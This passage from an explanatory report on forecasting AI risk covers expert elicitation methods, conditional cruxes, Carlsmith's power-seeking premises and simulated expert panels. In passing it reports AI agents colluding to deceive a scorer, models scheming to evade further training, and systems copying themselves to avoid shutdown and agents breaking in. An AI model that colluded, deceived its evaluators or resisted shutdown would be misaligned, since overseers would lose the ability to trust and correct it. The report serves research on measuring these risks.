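| Automated researchers reduced ten alignment failures | Moderate (down one level for indirectness) | Very low (down two for indirectness and one for risk of bias) |
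| OpenAI's agents cooperated to deceive a scorer | Very low (down one for indirectness) | Moderate (up one for the size of the effect) |

Samir thinks the experiment deserves only a small deduction because the methods carried over to larger models. He discounts the incident because it involved an unreleased model and impossible tasks. Tessa thinks nobody will be able to measure the most dangerous failures, so she learns little from success on ten measurable ones. She raises the grade of the incident because hundreds of agents took part. Both could defend every step under GRADE, yet Samir would report that the better evidence favours tractability and Tessa would report the opposite.

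Both may be stricter with the finding they like less. If Samir lowers the incident's grade by one level because OpenAI never released the model, he should explain why he doesn't lower the experiment's grade by more than one level for using small models. Tessa should explain why she treats bad behaviour in a 2026 model, but not a successful correction, as a guide to future systems. She might answer that greater capability makes bad behaviour more effective and corrections harder to check. That is a serious argument, but it is a claim about alignment, and she should state it openly rather than leave it implicit in a grade.

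The official could ask them first to agree on rules for indirectness, and then to grade descriptions of the two studies with the results removed. She could also ask for numbers in the style of Turner and colleagues. Suppose a training method halves the rate of lying in today's models. Samir thinks between 60% and 100% of this effect would carry over to much more capable systems, so he expects a reduction of 30–50%. Tessa thinks between 0% and 80% would carry over, so she expects 0–40%. Their ranges overlap a good deal, which was not clear from the labels "moderate" and "very low". They also now disagree about something researchers can start to measure, by applying the same method to each new generation of models and recording how much of the effect remains.

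## Discussion, and breaking a question into parts that can be checked

Samir and Tessa found some common ground once they replaced their grades with numbers and gave reasons for them. Some methods try to do this for a whole panel by having experts exchange reasons before an analyst combines their answers. In others, the analyst splits a large question into smaller ones that can be checked sooner. Discussion seems to improve forecasts of current events, but it has hardly changed anyone's mind about AI catastrophe. Splitting the question has done more to show why people disagree.

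### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts answer alone, and between rounds a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, ideally with the reasons behind them. Because nobody knows who said what, a famous or forceful expert has less influence than she would in a meeting.

The answers often move closer together, but this can happen without anyone learning anything. Suppose that after each round every expert moves a fraction $\lambda$ of the way towards the group's mean $\bar{x}$. Expert $i$'s answer changes from $x_i$ to

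$$x_i' = x_i + \lambda(\bar{x} - x_i)$$

For the panel of seven whose answers run from 0.1% to 80%, with $\lambda = 0.5$, two rounds narrow the range to between 13.7% and 33.7%. The mean is still 18.2%, so its accuracy has not changed. The median, however, has risen from 5% to 14.9%, although nobody has offered an argument. If the facilitator had shown the panel its median instead, and everyone had moved towards that, the median would have stayed at 5% and the mean would have dropped to 8.3%.

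Discussion improves the aggregate only if people with weak reasons change their estimates more than people with strong reasons. This is more likely if they can see each other's reasons. Hanea and colleagues cite reviews which found that experts in Delphi studies converged without becoming more accurate, and other work suggesting that feedback helps more when it includes the experts' reasoning.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) gives experts more room to argue. Each expert researches the question alone and gives a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate, in that order, so that the best estimate doesn't anchor the bounds. The experts then see one another's answers and discuss them with a facilitator. They don't have to reach agreement. Each then makes a second estimate anonymously, and the analyst combines these with a formula of her choice. The discussion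 also lets experts notice that they have read a question differently, which would have helped the summit's respondents, who had different ideas of what disempowerment meant.

Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol in the IARPA tournament. Most participants had better Brier scores after discussion than before, and those who posted more comments and shared more sources tended to score better. Discussion didn't seem to make the experts' errors more alike, which is a common worry. But the study had no control group that answered twice without discussion, so a second look at the question may have been enough to improve the scores. The most active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

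Participants could also hope to find decisive news on these questions and post a link to it, which nobody can do for questions about what AI will do by 2100. One question, for example, was whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan before April 2013.

#### A Delphi study of 24 risks

The Delphi study of 272 experts ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts agreed most about who is extremely vulnerable to AI risks and who has the main responsibility for preventing them. They still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, particularly for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment.

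The study did not ask how tractable each risk is, but it did ask experts to estimate the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual, and again if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The mean for AI misalignment fell from about 17% to 9%. These experts may think affordable measures could remove almost half of the danger, but the means for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks fell by similar proportions, so respondents may instead have cut every large number by a little under half. The scenario also left the measures unspecified, so two experts who imagined different measures could give different answers while agreeing about how hard alignment is.

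### Two attempts at persuasion

The XPT put much more effort into discussion. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and later in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they saw another team's reasoning. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement partly blamed the format. One often waited more than a week for a reply and by then had forgotten the original reasoning. Another could not remember ever changing their mind in a comment thread and had wanted to set up calls. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One reader of the full report pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusual.

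In April and May 2023, the institute tried again under better conditions. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The researchers recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The researchers defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

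| Question | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (asked at the start) | 0.10% | 25% |
| Same question (asked at the end) | 0.12% | 20% |
| By 2100, AI exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains | 90% | 88% |
| Year by which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
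| AI causes at least one of a broader set of severe harms within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group moved by five percentage points, but not all of that shift came from the discussion. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

Misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Scientists also fairly often keep their beliefs after working with people who disagree with them. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, of the researchers surveyed after adversarial collaborations, about 34% described some change in beliefs, 24% described none, and about 41% said it was complicated.

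### How much one answer can change a forecast

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates for 2100. To find them, they made conditional forecasts. If $q$ is the probability that the crux event happens, and a forecaster would put the risk at $p_1$ if it does and $p_0$ if it does not, then her estimate today should be

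$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

The Forecasting Research Institute gives two examples of a fairly informative question. In both, the event has a 20% chance of happening:

| | Risk today | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned forecaster | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Sceptical forecaster | 1% | 3.37% | 0.41% |

For the concerned forecaster, $0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$. She has a one-in-five chance of lowering her estimate by 18.8 points and a four-in-five chance of raising it by 4.7. The possible falls and rises balance exactly. If she expected the answer to make her more worried on average, she should already be more worried now. The average size of her change, in either direction, is

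$$2q(1-q)\,|p_1-p_0|$$

which comes to 7.5 points. For the sceptic it is 0.95 points, almost as large as his whole estimate.

To compare the two, an analyst can use the logarithmic score. A forecaster who believes $p$ expects a penalty of

$$H(p) = -p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce this penalty to zero. The answer to the crux removes only a fraction of it:

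$$\frac{H(p)-q\,H(p_1)-(1-q)\,H(p_0)}{H(p)}$$

This is about 5% for the concerned forecaster and 9% for the sceptic. So even a question whose answer could cut someone's estimate from 25% to 6% leaves most of their uncertainty in place. In each group, at least half the participants found a question that was roughly this informative or more so.

Conditional forecasts have the same form as LEAP's estimates under slow and rapid progress, and the official could easily misread either as a prediction of what a policy would achieve. A forecaster who doesn't think banning a new model would cause a catastrophe might still give a higher probability of catastrophe if governments ban it than if they don't, because a ban would be evidence that the model had done something alarming.

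#### The best crux

One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, or by about 5%.

That figure is small partly because it is in percentage points. A sceptic at 0.12% who became ten times as worried would move by only about one point, so any large narrowing of the gap has to come mostly from the concerned group. It is also small because the two groups wanted to know different things. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations that AI systems seek power in harmful ways. Learning about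 AI's near-term economic effects, or its progress in many capabilities, would not have changed either group's estimates much. This fits the finding that people's forecasts of AI progress have so far been little help in judging which long-run estimate to believe.

The wording could also lead to disputes. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding being deactivated" means. A system that rents computers from several cloud companies and restarts a copy whenever somebody deletes one would arguably qualify, but breaking into secure data centres and hiding there is much harder. If METR reported the first but not the second, the sceptics could say that the event had not happened.

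Another very informative question for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because peers who change their minds will have learned something important. That is a sensible reason to update, but it can't start a change of opinion within a group, because somebody has to be persuaded by something else first.

#### Agreement over a thousand years

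The last row of the earlier table covers extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a drop in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics' median for this broader set of harms over 1,000 years was 30%, not far below the concerned group's 40%.

If the sceptics thought the chance was the same every year, 30% over 1,000 years would imply about 2.7% by 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for existential catastrophe. They must think that most of the harm would come later, or that it would usually fall short of extinction or permanent collapse. The survey changed the period and the list of harms at once, so we can't tell from it which change matters more.

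The results narrow down the source of the disagreement. Both groups expect very capable AI this century. They differ on how soon after that AI systems will far surpass people at everything, how often the systems will develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These differences reflect different starting points. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group thought of how many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

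Many of the sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high. One thought a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies warrants the same policies as a 25% chance. An official who reads only "20% against 0.12%" might miss this and conclude that the sceptics consider the danger imaginary.

### Splitting an argument into premises

Instead of looking for a single crux, an analyst can split the whole argument for catastrophe into steps and ask for a probability at each. The best-known attempt is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave these probabilities in 2021 for events by 2070, each on the assumption that all the earlier premises are true:

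| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their situation | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that cause more than \$1 trillion of damage | 65% |
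| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying them gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The third premise is about how hard alignment is, and the table shows how much the overall estimate depends on it. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's other numbers but gives this premise 80% gets an overall estimate of 10%, and someone who gives it 4% gets 0.5%.

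The adversarial collaboration suggests which premises in this chain superforecasters would doubt. The sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters, gave a 90% chance to something like the first premise coming true by 2100. If we treat each group's medians as one person's beliefs, the chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group. Nearly all of the disagreement must then be about the later premises. Dangerous goals come under the third and fourth, while society's response and the difficulty of killing everyone mostly come under the fifth.

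#### Why an analyst should not multiply medians

Those last two percentages come from dividing one median by another, which is risky for the same reason as multiplying them. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and three experts give each step a probability:

| | First step | Second step, if the first happens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma | 80% | 30% | 24% |
| Victor | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Wanda | 80% | 80% | 64% |
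| Median | 80% | 80% | 24% |

The medians for the two steps multiply to 64%, but the median expert thinks the chance of both is 24%. If Wanda instead says 30% for each step, the medians multiply to 9%, while the median of the experts' own products is still 24%. One expert changing her mind cuts the product of the medians by a factor of seven, and neither 64% nor 9% matches what most of the panel believes.

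The analyst should therefore multiply each expert's own answers first and then take the median of the results. This is impossible if different experts answered different steps. In that case, she could report the answer to each step without giving an overall figure.

#### Long chains

A common objection to Carlsmith's method is that splitting an argument into many steps makes its conclusion look unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will probably kill everyone, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, or roughly 2% overall, but Trump won the nomination.

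People rarely give probabilities close to 100%, so multiplying their estimates for several steps can make the final probability much too low. If each of six steps has a 90% chance, the chance of all six is 53%. A forecaster who says 80% for each step gets 26%, and one who says 70% gets 12%. Forecasters may also forget that the probability of each step should assume the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has won five contests is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance in the sixth should be higher. A catastrophe could also happen in a way that the listed steps don't cover.

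Defenders of the method reply that several events are less likely to happen together than any one of them is alone, and that people easily overlook this when they hear a vivid story. The bias can also affect arguments for safety. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. This part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole part, an evaluator would need to be about 99.3% confident in each component. If she cautiously said 97% for each, she would be only 81% confident in the whole. Caution about each component therefore makes the system look more dangerous, whereas caution about each step in Carlsmith's chain makes AI look safer.

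To check for the bias, the official could ask the same experts to list what has to go right for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and to estimate the probability of each of those steps too. If the chain for catastrophe gives 5% and the chain for safety gives 60%, the experts still have to account for the other 35%. They should also estimate the overall probability of catastrophe directly and reconcile it with both chains before she uses any of the numbers.

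### Simulated experts

Splitting up a question creates many more to answer, and human experts are slow and expensive. Barrett and colleagues therefore used a simulated Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge possible flaws in the safety case. The copies played 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or policy analyst, and received a summary of the answers after each round. The process stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds.

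On 100 resolved questions from Metaculus, the panel was better calibrated than the human crowd, and its probabilities were less extreme. As Ana's forecasts showed, a well-calibrated forecaster can still be unable to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The weights are also hard to reconcile with the purpose of a Delphi study. A copy got more weight if its answers varied less from round to round, so a copy whose answers didn't respond to the others' could outweigh one whose answers improved.

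The panel gave a 67% chance that AI developers' incentives would discourage them from shutting systems down, and a 19% chance that models would scheme to get around further training. Across ten runs, each estimate had a standard deviation of only four to seven percentage points, so the method is repeatable. But the copies would also repeat any mistake the underlying model makes, so 50 of them may be little more informative than one.

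Other researchers have compared simulated panels with people. For a model of ransomware attacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) found that simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. However, the simulated experts sometimes estimated that AI would help attackers less if it could do a harder task than if it could do only an easier one, which makes little sense. Their answers also varied less than the humans' did, so a reader could mistake their agreement for certainty. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) mentions an earlier study in which simulated ratings were only moderately correlated with human ones and tended to be too high.

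Agreement with human experts is a useful test of a simulated panel only if the experts are right, and nobody knows whether they are right about AI risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls the results promising but notes that benchmarks such as ForecastBench do not yet cover the technical questions that matter most for AI risk. For now, it is probably safer to use simulated panels alongside human experts, as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) does with experts who follow the IDEA protocol. The official could also test a questionnaire on a simulated panel to find ambiguous wording before taking up experts' time.

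### Questions about alignment that somebody can check

"How hard is alignment?" has no deadline and no agreed test, but parts of it can have both. The official could put questions like these to her experts:

| Question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2028, will a training method that halved lying in 2026 models still reduce it by at least 30% in the most capable model on sale? | Failures that no test measures, and models that behave well because they recognise the test |
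| By the end of 2028, will a weaker AI system train a stronger one to match its developer's own version on an audit that neither system has seen? | Cases where the stronger system is far ahead of its trainer |
| By the end of 2028, if one team secretly trains unwanted goals into ten models, will outside auditors identify at least nine of them within two weeks each? | Goals that arise by accident, which may be harder to find than planted ones |
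| By the end of 2029, will METR report that an AI system can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a laboratory? | Whether the system would do any of this without instructions |
| In 2028, will leading AI companies disclose fewer break-ins by their own agents than in 2026? | Break-ins that companies miss or conceal, and changes in the number of agents |

Each would need more detail before anyone could forecast it, including the exact test and a person to judge the result. The first would help settle the argument between Samir and Tessa. Samir expected a reduction of 30–50% to carry over to much more capable systems, so he might give a 95% chance of "yes". Tessa expected 0–40% and might say 25%. If the official trusts them equally now, a "yes" should raise the official's confidence in Samir's view to 79%, and a "no" should lower it to 6%. Few questions about extinction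 could give her as much evidence in two years.

All five answers could be encouraging while alignment remained unsolved. The questions concern systems that people can test, and much of the worry is about later systems whose work nobody will be able to check. Companies might also train their models to pass these tests. The answers will probably be correlated, since a single advance in training could improve several of them.

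The official should therefore also ask each expert for the probability of catastrophe if the answer to each question is "yes" and if it is "no". In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment, so the first three questions would probably matter more to concerned experts and the fourth more to sceptics. If an expert says that none of the answers would change their estimate, the official can ask them to write a question whose answer would.
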